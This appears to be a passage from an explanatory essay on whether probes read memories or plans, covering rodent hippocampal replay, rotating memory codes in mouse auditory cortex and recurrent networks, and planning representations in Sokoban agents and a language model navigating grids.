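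Gillespie and colleagues suggest that replay in the earlier study led to the home well because rats had been rewarded there so often. Replay may have matched the future path better than the past one only because replay of the path just run is suppressed. They do not dispute that the replayed sequences led to the home well. A probe can therefore correctly decode the content of every replay without showing what the replay is for.

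### Predicting the next choice

The two accounts differ on whether replay of an arm predicts the rat's next choice after accounting for past visits and rewards. Suppose a rat has learned that arm 3 has a reward and goes there on 80% of trials. It also replays arm 3 on half of all trials, because reward makes replay more likely. If the rat goes to arm 3 on 80% of trials both with and without the replay, the replay adds no information about its next choice, even though a visit to arm 3 usually follows.

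Gillespie and colleagues compared correct trials with errors while the goal stayed the same. If replay of the next arm, the one the rat was about to enter, guided its choice, too little of that replay might lead to errors. Two rats showed no difference, and the other two replayed the next arm more often before errors. A statistical model given the number of replays of the last arm, the next arm, the current goal and the previous goal distinguished correct trials from errors little better than chance.

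The relationship could also be negative, since an animal might replay a place in order to avoid it. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes a rat whose only two replays at the choice point ran up an arm where it could get a shock, after which it took the safe arm. Two events are weak evidence, and most replay in that study happened at the reward site between trials, with no bias towards the arms of the coming choice. Gillespie and colleagues also tested for avoidance and found that replay of the previous goal made a visit there neither more nor less likely.

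This is good evidence against a simple planning account, but the design could miss a weak planning signal. On search trials the last arm and the next arm differ, but the rat may not have settled on an arm yet. On repeat trials it probably has, but the next arm is usually also the last arm, and replay of the last arm is suppressed, which could mask the signal. Comparing correct trials with errors helps, but the comparison only counts replays and would miss a difference in how other brain areas respond to them.

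A 2019 experiment by Shin and colleagues, cited by Gillespie and colleagues, provides some evidence of such a difference. The content of replay did not predict the next path, but activity in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex was better coordinated when the replay depicted that path. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that this coordination accompanies good performance but does not cause it.

Other recordings do link replay to performance. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found that replay depicted places relevant to the current task when rats arrived at a reward site and just before they left, and that this replay predicted the accuracy of their decisions. Replay during long pauses did not favour task-relevant places. The memory account also doesn't easily explain why replay in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena favoured the home well less when the rat was about to go elsewhere. Reward history explains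 only why replay would favour that well in general.

### When in the pause the replay occurs

Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, report that a rat's replays avoid the path it has just run for three seconds after it stops, and that replays of past experience predominate later in the pause. Foster also led the 2013 experiment with Pfeiffer.

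The preprint of this study, *Self-avoidance dominates the selection of hippocampal replay*, adds that replays early in the pause mostly depict the future path. Replay would therefore look like planning or memory depending on whether an experimenter decoded only the early replays or only the late ones. The most telling cases are those in which the rat is about to retrace the path it has just run. Early replays then depict somewhere else, whereas a plan ought to depict the coming path even if the rat has just used it.

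Mallory and colleagues explain the avoidance with a model in which recently active neurons tire, so that activity spreads to cells that have not just fired. If that is right, the future path can beat the past one in a comparison like Pfeiffer and Foster's without any planning at all. (The late return of past experience needs something more, because it depended on input from the cortex.)

In people, too, the paths replayed depend on when replay happens. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome and had nothing left to decide, replay favoured paths they had visited less in the recent past. Replay may therefore serve planning before a choice and memory preservation after it. However, extra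 replay before a choice doesn't show that the choice depended on it.

Recent opinion on rodent replay leans towards memory and learning. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of the rodent evidence, finds "only marginal evidence" that replay guides decisions as an animal makes them. It favours the view that awake replay supports learning for later use and marks memories for strengthening during sleep. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, fitted learning models to rats' choices over several days. The best model included replay that favoured experiences in which the reward had differed from what the rat expected. Such replay would influence behaviour by changing what the rat knows, and it needn't specify the next turn.

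### Interrupting replay

Replay that predicts a choice doesn't necessarily cause it, so several groups have interfered with replay directly. They usually detect a ripple as it begins and stop it with a small electric shock to the fibres that connect the two hippocampi. In earlier experiments, rats learned an alternating route more slowly when experimenters cut ripples short, and faster when they prolonged them. Gillespie and colleagues point out that these results fit either account, because a rat might learn slowly if it can't plan or if its memory of the maze isn't being updated.

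In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and colleagues (2024) used rats that already knew the rules and had to remember new locations on each trial or each day, so the slow learning of a fixed rule did not enter the comparison. In one task, five rats visited four arms of a maze and then, within about a minute, had to find the other four without a mistake. They succeeded on 68% of trials when shocks interrupted the ripples, 73% when the shocks came too late to interrupt them, and 72% when there were no shocks. In another task, rats learned which four arms held food that day, and they learned about as fast with interruption as without. Results were similar in a third task. Deceuninck and colleagues suggest that awake replay affects behaviour gradually, over hours or longer.

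The intervals around the first two percentages were wide (57 to 77% and 63 to 81%), so a modest harm could have gone undetected. A more basic problem is that replay can occur without a ripple, as Widloski and Foster (2025) found in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, and a device that waits for ripples would not interrupt such replay.

The hippocampus may not be necessary for the behaviour that replay seemed to plan. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal with the hippocampus disabled, in a task like Pfeiffer and Foster's. An intact rat could still use replay, since it may have several ways to navigate home.

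All these interruptions also remove replay regardless of what it depicts. A more precise experiment would decode each replay as it happened and interrupt only those of one arm, to see whether the rat then chose that arm less often. An even better experiment would replace a replay of one arm with a replay of another, as activation patching does with activations in an artificial network.

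## Memories of sounds in mice and of images in recurrent networks

A decoder trained on a running rat can read replay only because place cells keep their preferred places when the rat stops. Neurons elsewhere in the brain don't always keep their preferences. Libby and Buschman (2021), in *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*, recorded from the auditory cortex of mice and found that the activity carrying a sound soon rotated nearly at right angles to its original direction. A probe trained while the mouse hears the sound therefore misses the memory of it, even though the same population of neurons still holds the information.

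### Four chords in a row

Seven mice listened to 1,500 four-chord sequences a day for four days, with no task to do. Each chord lasted 100 milliseconds, with a gap of 75 milliseconds before the next.

Each sequence opened with the chords A then B, or X then Y. The third chord was usually C after A and B, and C* after X and Y. It broke this rule on 20% of trials, and was a mixture of C and C* on another 12%. The last chord was always D.

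Libby and Buschman trained one linear probe, which I will call the hearing probe, to tell A from X while those chords were playing. They trained another, the memory probe, to make the same distinction from activity during the third chord, about a quarter of a second after A or X had ended. They trained the memory probe on equal numbers of each kind of sequence, so the third chord did not predict the first.

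On the fourth day, each probe picked up little of the signal for A or X in the other's period. Along the hearing probe's direction, the signal was 0.33 while the chord played and 0.01 during the third chord, in units scaled to the spread between trials. Along the memory probe's direction, it was 0.05 and then 0.23.

The figure of 0.01 averages two opposite effects. As the mice learned that C follows A, the activity for the two chords grew more alike. In the study's 2019 preprint, the angle between the direction separating A from X and the direction separating C from C* fell from 94° to 77° over the four days. Hearing C therefore pushed activity towards A, whether the sequence had begun with A or X. The hearing probe was correct when C followed A but tended to be wrong when C followed X.

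On the usual sequences, the hearing probe would have been responding to the chord playing at that moment, but an experimenter who tested it only on those sequences would have concluded that it transferred from a percept to a memory. The mistake is detectable on the unusual sequences, where the remembered chord differs from the current one. The memory probe still worked on those sequences.

The learned association also had an effect in the other direction. Libby and Buschman trained a probe on C and C* played on their own, which amounts to a localizer. On the first day, it detected neither chord reliably during the opening chord. By the fourth day, it detected C while A was playing, a quarter of a second before C was due. A probe trained on heard chords can therefore respond to a chord that has not sounded yet. The response reflects an expectation about the input rather than a plan, because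 the mouse was not going to produce the chord.

Because B always followed A and Y always followed X, the memory probe could have been detecting a memory of the second chord, or of the pair, rather than of the first chord alone. Either way, the auditory cortex kept information about how the sequence had opened. The mice had no need to use that information. When this memory was stronger just before an unexpected third chord, the response to that chord was also stronger, which is consistent with the memory helping to detect surprises but doesn't establish that it does.

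### Stable and switching neurons

To find out how the code turned, Libby and Buschman sorted the 522 neurons by how their preference for A or X changed during the sequence. Stable neurons kept their preference, while switching neurons reversed it. If a switching neuron fired more for A than for X while the chord played, it later fired more on trials that had opened with X. Stable neurons with a clear preference made up 40% of the total, and switching neurons with a clear preference made up 13%.

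Stable and switching neurons both contributed to both probes. In the hearing probe, their average weights towards the chord they initially preferred were 0.18 and 0.14, respectively, and in the memory probe they were 0.17 and −0.12. This is evidence against the simpler idea that one group of neurons encodes the sound during hearing and a separate group encodes it in memory.

A model with four neurons shows how switching turns a code. Suppose each neuron fires 0.5 above its average for one sound and 0.5 below it for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. A probe trained while the sound plays gives every neuron a weight of ½, so its scores centre on +1 and −1, again with noise of 0.5. After the sound ends, k of the four neurons reverse their preference. The angle θ between the old pattern and the new one then satisfies

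cos θ = (4 − 2k) / 4

The old probe's scores now centre on +cos θ and −cos θ, so the formula for accuracy on a second task gives Φ(cos θ / 0.5).

| Neurons that switch | Turn of the code | Old probe tested on the memory | Probe retrained on the memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 4 | 0° | 98% | 98% |
| 1 of 4 | 60° | 84% | 98% |
| 2 of 4 | 90° | 50% | 98% |
| 4 of 4 | 180° | 2% | 98% |

The four neurons carry the same amount of information in every row. When two of them switch, the old probe's accuracy falls to chance because the contributions of the stable and switching neurons cancel. Retraining the probe fixes this by giving the switching neurons negative weights.

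Among the mouse neurons with a clear preference, stable ones outnumbered those that switched by about three to one. In the model this ratio gives a turn of 60°, but Libby and Buschman describe the memory code as nearly orthogonal to the sensory one. Counting neurons is too crude to predict the angle because some neurons carry a stronger signal than others, and the count leaves out neurons with weak preferences, which may also contribute.

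### Why a turn protects the memory

Suppose the model's memory has a value of +1 along its own direction, and a new, opposite sound pushes activity by −1 along the direction for heard sounds. If the memory direction had not rotated away from the direction for heard sounds, the two would cancel and a memory probe would score 50%. With a 60° rotation, half of the push acts along the memory direction, which reduces the memory's value to 0.5 and the probe's accuracy to 84%. With a 90° rotation, the push does not change the memory's value, and the probe's accuracy stays at 98%.

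In Quanta Magazine's *The Brain ‘Rotates’ Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), Buschman compared the rotation to running out of room on a sheet of notes, turning the paper and writing in the margins. He and Libby also used computational models to argue that stable and switching neurons are an efficient way to rotate memories, since the alternatives they considered needed more neurons and more energy.

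The same article describes earlier findings that while a monkey prepares a movement, neurons in its motor cortex represent that movement at right angles to the signals that drive the muscles. This is a problem for localizers. Henderson and colleagues' button-press probe did transfer to planned presses, but a similar probe on single neurons might miss a plan that was there.

Brain scans may be less sensitive to changes in individual neurons because each voxel pools many of them. If one of the model's four neurons switches its preferred sound, their summed activity still rises for the same sound, but half as strongly. If two switch, the sum no longer distinguishes the sounds. So in a scan, a percept probe can transfer to a memory even though the underlying code has rotated a long way, or fail even though the neurons have lost no information.

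### Training at one moment and testing at another

Cross-temporal decoding can detect such a turn. It works like a cross-task test, but compares moments instead of tasks. The experimenter cuts each trial into short windows, trains a probe on each window, and tests every probe on every window. The results form a square grid, with training time along one side and testing time along the other. The diagonal shows how well each probe decodes new trials from its own window, and the other cells show how well it transfers to other windows.

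If the code stays the same over time, accuracy is high across a whole block of the grid. If the code keeps changing, accuracy is high only in a band around the diagonal. If the network loses the information, accuracy falls to chance on the diagonal too. Libby and Buschman used 25-millisecond windows, moved forward 10 milliseconds at a time. Probes trained in the period of the first chord or the third worked within that period but transferred poorly to the other.

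It matters how far apart the compared moments are. Suppose that the code in the four-neuron example turned by 30° from each window to the next, always in the same plane. A probe would score 96% one window later, 84% two windows later and 50% three windows later. An experimenter who compared only neighbouring windows would conclude that the code was stable, while the first and fourth windows would have no direction in common. (In a language model the relevant gap may be many sentences, since what a direction stands for can change over a conversation.)

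Results on the diagonal also need careful interpretation, because a retrained probe will use anything that separates the labels at that moment. Mostert and colleagues' memory probe stayed above chance for eight seconds, apparently partly because of eye movements. In the mice, the memory probe may have used the second chord. Success after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the original content survived in a new format, since the probe may be reading something else that correlates with the label.

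### Nine tasks with images

Researchers can study these changes in recurrent neural networks while recording every unit. A recurrent network takes in its input one step at a time and feeds its activity back into itself, so it can keep information from earlier steps. Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024), in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, trained such networks on N-back tasks, in which the network receives a series of images and has to report whether the current one matches the one N steps earlier.

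The nine N-back tasks used an N of 1, 2 or 3 and required a match on the object's location, identity or category. In the 3-back tasks, the network had to hold three objects in memory while it took in a fourth, so memories competed with a new percept at almost every step.

The images showed computer-generated objects from four categories, with two objects in each category. Each object could appear in one of four locations. A vision network already trained to recognise photographs converted each image into activations, from which probes could read the object's category, identity and location with over 99% accuracy. The recurrent network received these activations and a code for the current task, and at each step it output "match", "no match" or "no action". The trained recurrent networks scored above 90% on familiar objects seen from new angles, but did much worse on new objects.

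Networks trained on only one task did not generally preserve the properties that the task ignored, but networks trained on tasks about all three properties kept all three. Probes could read even the properties irrelevant to the current task with more than 85% accuracy. In these networks, a category probe would therefore succeed during a location task, even though the answer did not depend on category.

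Lei and colleagues tested whether the networks used the relevant property by steering them along a probe's direction and measuring how likely the networks were to give each answer. They report that steering along the relevant directions affected the answers.

Lei and colleagues then trained probes during one task and tested them during another. The probes transferred across all the tasks in plain recurrent networks, but mostly did not in two common gated designs, the GRU and the LSTM, which have additional learned controls over how much of its old activity each unit keeps. Lei and colleagues chose the sizes of the networks so that all three designs performed about equally well, so the difference would not have been visible in their behaviour.

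This result makes a failed cross-task test harder to interpret. A probe for location can work during a 1-back location task and fail during a 2-back category task, even though the object shown is in the same place. The content is a percept in both tasks, and only the instruction differs. An experimenter who took the failure as evidence of a different kind of content would be wrong about every gated network in the study.

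Accuracy alone also doesn't show why the gated networks failed. The task code is part of the input, so it could rotate the directions that carry location, or it could raise and lower activity enough to misplace the probe's threshold. Lei and colleagues favour the first explanation and conclude that gated networks use separate subspaces for separate tasks. Refitting only the offset b on the second task would be a simple way to rule out a misplaced threshold.

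### From a new image to an old one

A probe trained when an object appeared became less accurate at later steps. Some theories hold that human working memory has fixed slots, each of which keeps one object until it is needed. If the networks had worked this way, the probe would have stayed accurate for as long as the network remembered the object.

The probes did transfer between images that had just arrived. A probe trained on the first image when it appeared could read the third image when it appeared, with almost no loss of accuracy. The network therefore encodes every new image in the same way, and the code changes while the image is held in memory. Lei and colleagues call the resulting formats chronological memory subspaces.

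In networks trained on several properties, the probes for new images also recovered some of their accuracy when the network had to compare the old image with the current one. Lei and colleagues suggest that recall partly restores the memory's original format.

The probe may instead have been reading the current image. Suppose the probe picks one of the four locations, and half of the comparisons are matches, meaning that the current object is in the same place as the remembered one. A probe that read only the current location would then be right about the remembered location 50% of the time, compared with 25% if the two images were unrelated. Testing the probe only on comparisons that don't match would separate the explanations, because a probe that read only the current location would always be wrong about the remembered one.

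### Rotating the probes to fit

Lei and colleagues next asked whether the change from one step to the next followed a rule. They used orthogonal Procrustes analysis, which finds the rotation or reflection that best maps one set of vectors onto another. The columns of a matrix P hold the weights of the probes at one step, and the columns of Q hold the weights of the corresponding probes at the next step. The method finds the matrix R that minimizes the sum of squared differences between RP and Q, subject to RᵀR = I, which means R can't stretch the vectors. The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of QPᵀ.

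Probes rotated in this way were nearly as accurate at the later step as probes trained there. This result alone doesn't show that the network applies the same rotation every time. In a space of 256 dimensions, some rotation will carry any direction onto any other, and any four directions onto four others if the angles within each set are the same. A good fit therefore shows only that the network preserved the angles between, for example, its four location probes.

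In a more demanding test, Lei and colleagues applied the rotation measured on one image to the probes for another image of the same age, and accuracy stayed high. Accuracy fell when they replaced the rotation of an image's code at one step with its rotation at the next step.

For example, suppose every image's code turns by 90° in the first step after the image appears and by 30° in the second, in the same plane. The first turn is the same for all images, so a turn measured on one image can be applied to another. Using the second turn instead of the first would leave the probe 60° off, and its accuracy in the four-neuron example would drop from 98% to 84%.

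The pattern held when Lei and colleagues extended N to 4, added textured backgrounds, and used more categories and objects. They caution that the results might differ for other memory tasks, other architectures or larger networks.

Procrustes alignment seems more useful for checking whether a memory keeps the internal arrangement of the percept, with the same locations near each other and the same ones far apart, than for adapting a percept probe to read memories. Finding the rotation needed to adapt the probe requires labelled examples of memories, and an experimenter who has those could simply train a memory probe.

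### Networks that leave the memory where it was

A network can protect a memory without rotating its representation. In *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits* (2025), Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues trained recurrent networks to remember a direction between 0° and 360° while ignoring a second direction that appeared during the wait. Networks trained without the distractor remembered the direction to within 10° on average but failed once a distractor appeared, so learning to keep a memory had not taught them to protect it.

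In the networks trained with distractors, most units changed their preferred direction between the first stimulus and the end of the wait. The connections stayed fixed, but the input no longer jointly drove the units that now shared a preference. By this measure, the input's effect on the memory fell to about 6% of its earlier strength, averaged over 20 networks.

Zahorodnii and colleagues also built networks by hand, each with a single means of protection:

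- a gate that shuts out new input once the memory has formed
- connections within the memory so strong that new input can hardly move it
- units whose preferences scatter at random after the first stimulus
- a mixture of stable units and slightly fewer units that reverse their preference

All four resisted the distractor about as well as the trained networks did, but a percept probe should perform very differently across them. The gate and the strong connections leave the code in place, so the probe should transfer. Scattered preferences should reduce its accuracy to about chance. When stable units slightly outnumber reversing ones, the code rotates by a little under 90°, and transfer should be weak. We therefore can't identify a memory by a percept probe's failure, or infer from the probe's success that the memory is exposed to new input.

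In recordings from monkeys, activity in the medial superior temporal area, a region that processes visual motion, most resembled that of a network with both a gate and reversing units.

### Memories in the format of an answer

A memory can also change format when the network learns how the memory will be used. Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023), in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, trained 30 plain recurrent networks on a task that other researchers had given to monkeys. Each network received two colours, one at each of two locations, and held both for seven steps. A cue then indicated one location, and after a further wait the network had to output the colour shown there.

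Similar colours produced similar activity, so the activity for the colours at each location formed a ring that lay roughly in a plane. Before the cue, the planes for the two locations were at right angles. After the cue, they were about 6° apart on average, and the same colours lined up on the two rings. A probe trained on trials with one location cued then also worked on trials with the other location cued. Activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex had shown the same change from right angles to parallel planes.

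Piwek and colleagues see this as consistent with theories in which such a cue turns a memory into a "prospective, action-oriented format", which would mean that the colour is already becoming a plan. But their networks always output the colour they remembered, so the memory and the coming output had the same label on every trial, as the stimulus and the response do in task A. We therefore can't tell from the parallel planes alone whether they hold the memory or the coming output.

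In another of their simulations, the parallel planes developed only when the network had to hold the cued colour for several steps before answering. This complicates the planning account, because if the shared format existed just to produce the answer, one might expect it to develop without the wait too. Piwek and colleagues suggest that the format may make the memory more robust.

Ehrlich and Murray make a broader claim in the title of their 2022 paper, *Geometry of neural computation unifies working memory and planning*, which Lei and colleagues cite among the neural-network models of working memory. If working memory and planning share one geometry, the question of whether a probe reads a memory or a plan may have no single answer for some activity.

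Conditional plans are one case where this could happen. On Henderson and colleagues' uninformative trials, people had seen a dot but could not choose a finger until a half-light, half-dark disk appeared. They might have remembered that the dot was at the top of the circle, or they might have prepared a rule to press left if the light half was on top and right if it was at the bottom. As long as the fingers keep their meanings, positions and rules match one to one. A probe trained and tested under that arrangement would score the same whether the brain held the position or the rule.

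Swapping the fingers separates position from rule, because the rule that used to go with a dot at the top now goes with a dot at the bottom. A supposed position probe that had really learned the rules would then output "bottom" for "top" and score below chance, whereas a true position probe would be unaffected.

Henderson and colleagues did swap the fingers between sessions, and their checkerboard probe was an even better safeguard because it came from a task in which position had nothing to do with fingers. But while the visual cortex held the position, other parts of the brain could have held the rule, which would count as both a memory of the dot and a plan for the finger. An experimenter can find out whether a given area follows the position or the rule only by changing how one depends on the other.

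## Game-playing and robot agents: the scene in front of them or the next moves

When an agent can see a whole puzzle, the layout often determines the sensible next move. A probe that predicts the move may therefore be detecting something about the layout, just as a probe trained on task A may detect the stimulus instead of the response. But experimenters can alter any unit in an artificial agent and watch what the agent does next, whereas nobody has yet altered a single replay in a rat and watched what the rat does next.

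### Sokoban and the agent that plays it

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes and four targets.

The agent is a recurrent network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. At each update, a layer combines a square's activations with those of neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Bush and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to reward more likely. The agent is "model-free", meaning it has no built-in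 component for predicting how a move will change the board.

DRC agents solve more puzzles when given extra time before their first move. This suggests planning, though good rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network.

### Two labels for every square

They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The experimenters can assign the labels only after the agent has finished the puzzle, based on what it did.

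The smallest probe used only the 32 activations at the square itself and had 160 weights, one per activation for each of the five possible labels. A larger probe also used the eight surrounding squares and had 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

They used the macro F1 score because accuracy would have been misleading when the correct label for most squares is "never". For one label, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and R is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five labels, so "left" counts as much as "never". If 80% of squares were "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would have an accuracy of 80% but a macro F1 of 18%.

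The probes on the agent's activations scored far higher than probes on the raw board. Adding the surrounding squares improved the raw-board probes a lot but barely improved the activation probes. This means the agent's activations at a single square already contain information about other parts of the board.

That information may describe the layout rather than a plan. Suppose a corridor leads right from a box to a target. Activity encoding this fact would predict most pushes along the corridor, even if the agent had not yet chosen a route. A linear probe on nine raw squares can't trace a corridor, so if a probe on the network's activity beats it, that shows only that the network has processed the layout.

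### More time with the same board

Bush and colleagues then made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over these ticks although the board didn't change, so the improvement must have come from the network's own processing. That processing could still have been a slow analysis of the layout, since information about a distant wall may take several ticks to reach a square.

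The decoded routes in individual levels look more like planning. In one level, the route at first took a box down through a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind the box. Over the next few ticks, the route changed to a longer one that worked. In other levels, several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Bush and colleagues take such revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but these are selected examples on levels they designed to make plans easy to see.

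### Making the agent take the long way

To test whether the decoded routes help cause the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues steered it on levels that offered a short and a long route. The small probe has a vector of 32 weights for each label. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route began. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

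The experiments used 200 levels to test the agent's own path and another 200 to test a box's path. Each set had 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions. The experiments also included random vectors of similar length.

| Layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
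| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often diverted the agent too, though their success rates varied widely. Without that comparison, the 56.2% success rate for the box's path in the first layer would look like stronger evidence than it is. In the third layer, the gap between the probe vectors and the random vectors is large for both paths. The agent still had to finish the puzzle, so the probe vectors were not simply disrupting its play.

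### Good predictions with little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent on difficult standard levels. They altered activity one square at a time, without providing a convenient second route. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Changes that altered the action as intended | Best case |
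| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but changing the activity that the next-box probe read altered the agent's action only 5.5% of the time. A probe's high score is therefore a poor guide to whether the network uses the activation direction the probe reads.

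The agent often did not follow a change that would have got a box stuck, so Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. This best-case measure raised the success rate for the box from 49.3% to 82.5%. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so the rise may come more from the extra attempts than from excluding bad moves.

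Another result links the decoded plan to behaviour without altering the network's activity. The agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. At the start of these loops, the box-direction probe had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at matched moments outside them. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during the loops and 0.60 elsewhere. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. The agent seems to walk in loops when its plan is incomplete, which gives the network time to improve it.

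### Larger boards and the missing value

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on small boards worked on larger ones. The recurrent layers can process a board of any size, but the network's output layers accept only 10 × 10 squares, including the outer wall. The team replaced the output layers with probes that predicted the next action at every square, then combined these predictions into one move. They fitted both the probes and the step that combined their predictions on small boards.

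The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions, and 38 of 203 that were larger in one. It solved only 221 of 486 levels from the same collection that were no larger than the training boards, so its results on the larger ones are less weak than they look. The next-action probes therefore kept working on many larger boards. The test did not include the box-direction probe, so it provides little evidence that long plans also keep their format.

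Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from searching, which means generating several plans, estimating how good each would be and choosing the best. They could not find such estimates with a probe. The thinking time the agent needed also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense.

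Bush and colleagues include the evaluation of plans in their definition of planning, and infer that evaluation from the revised routes. The failed value probe is only weak evidence against this inference, because the network could store values in a format that the probe can't decode. Both groups agree that the network stores future moves and that these affect its behaviour.

### Channels that store future moves

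Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), that they could read the plan without training a probe. Each of the 32 activations at a square belongs to a channel, a map of the board with one value per square. In a "right" channel for boxes, a high value at a square means a box there will move right. Of the network's 96 channels, 20 mainly carry future box moves, 10 carry the agent's moves and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels.

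One of their experiments helps separate a plan from a percept. They erased a channel's value from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. This removed what the channel had stored but kept what the network could work out immediately from the scene. Erasing the path channels this way reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

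The network was relying on moves it had computed earlier. If the path channels had only described the board, erasing their old values should have done little harm, because the board was still visible. The path channels therefore hold both a plan and a working memory, since the network has to store its plan while carrying it out.

The network can also change how it stores a planned move before the agent makes it. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the network holds the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. A probe that used only the short-term channels would miss the later move until that transfer.

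The connection weights show how the network builds its routes:

1. Weights from the input raise the path channels' values near the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Weights between path channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route and can spread back along it. This erases its last few steps and lets another route develop.
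4. When routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

The competition between routes may be why the earlier search for values failed. The network could select one route by resolving many local competitions, without computing a value for a whole plan.

This mechanism is stronger evidence for a plan than a probe's score, which would be just as high if the activity described corridors or predicted the agent's moves without influencing them. The mechanism connects the board to the route and the route to the action, and experimenters can test each connection by changing it. For example, if the weights in the second step build the route, strengthening them should help the agent maintain longer routes, which a correlation between activity and moves would give no reason to expect. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although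 it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

The channels also help explain why steering the agent's own direction had worked so rarely. In the best case, changing the agent-movement channels altered the action 53.2% of the time, and changing the box-movement channels altered it 86.3% of the time. The agent-movement channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test included moments when it was.

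The account is incomplete, since the researchers labelled the channels largely by inspection and could not interpret 21 of them. But they found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

### A language model's map of a grid

A language model has no unit set aside for each square, so its map and its plan are harder to find. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, as it moved through grids towards a goal. The model received each grid as text, with one token per cell, reasoned in writing and then gave one move. Arghal and colleagues trained separate probes for the model's map of the grid and for its upcoming moves, using activations from just before and just after the reasoning.

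The map probe received the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A probe with a hidden layer reached 75.7% accuracy on 11 × 11 grids, while a linear probe reached 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

However, the linear probe could not have read a map from the activations, however the network encoded it. The probe adds a score based on the activations to a score based on the coordinates. A different grid changes the first score by the same amount for every cell, so it can't raise the predicted chance of the goal being in one cell while lowering it in another. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

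In the decoded map, the probe often labelled several neighbouring cells as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the actual goal, even on 15 × 15 grids. The map's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

### Predicting ten moves at once

The plan probe predicted up to ten moves. A probe that predicts each move from its own earlier predictions could produce much of the route by guessing. After "right, right", another "right" is a good guess even if the model's activity encodes only the first move.

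Arghal and colleagues therefore used a one-shot probe, which outputs all ten moves together. Each move has its own slot, and every slot uses the same activations without receiving another slot's answer. They trained the probe on the moves the model made in 3,000 runs and tested it on 300 others.

Arghal and colleagues counted a prediction of N moves as correct only if all N were right. Their best probe predicted the first move 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it. For five moves, predictions were more accurate with activations from before the reasoning, at 7.3%. Random guessing among four directions would get all five right 0.1% of the time. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from longer plans towards the next move.

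A one-shot probe can still use a shortcut, because every slot can detect the same first move and repeat it. If one route in six ran straight for five steps, repeating the first move would be right about 7% of the time before reasoning, which is close to the observed score. Repeating the first move would therefore be a better baseline than random guessing.

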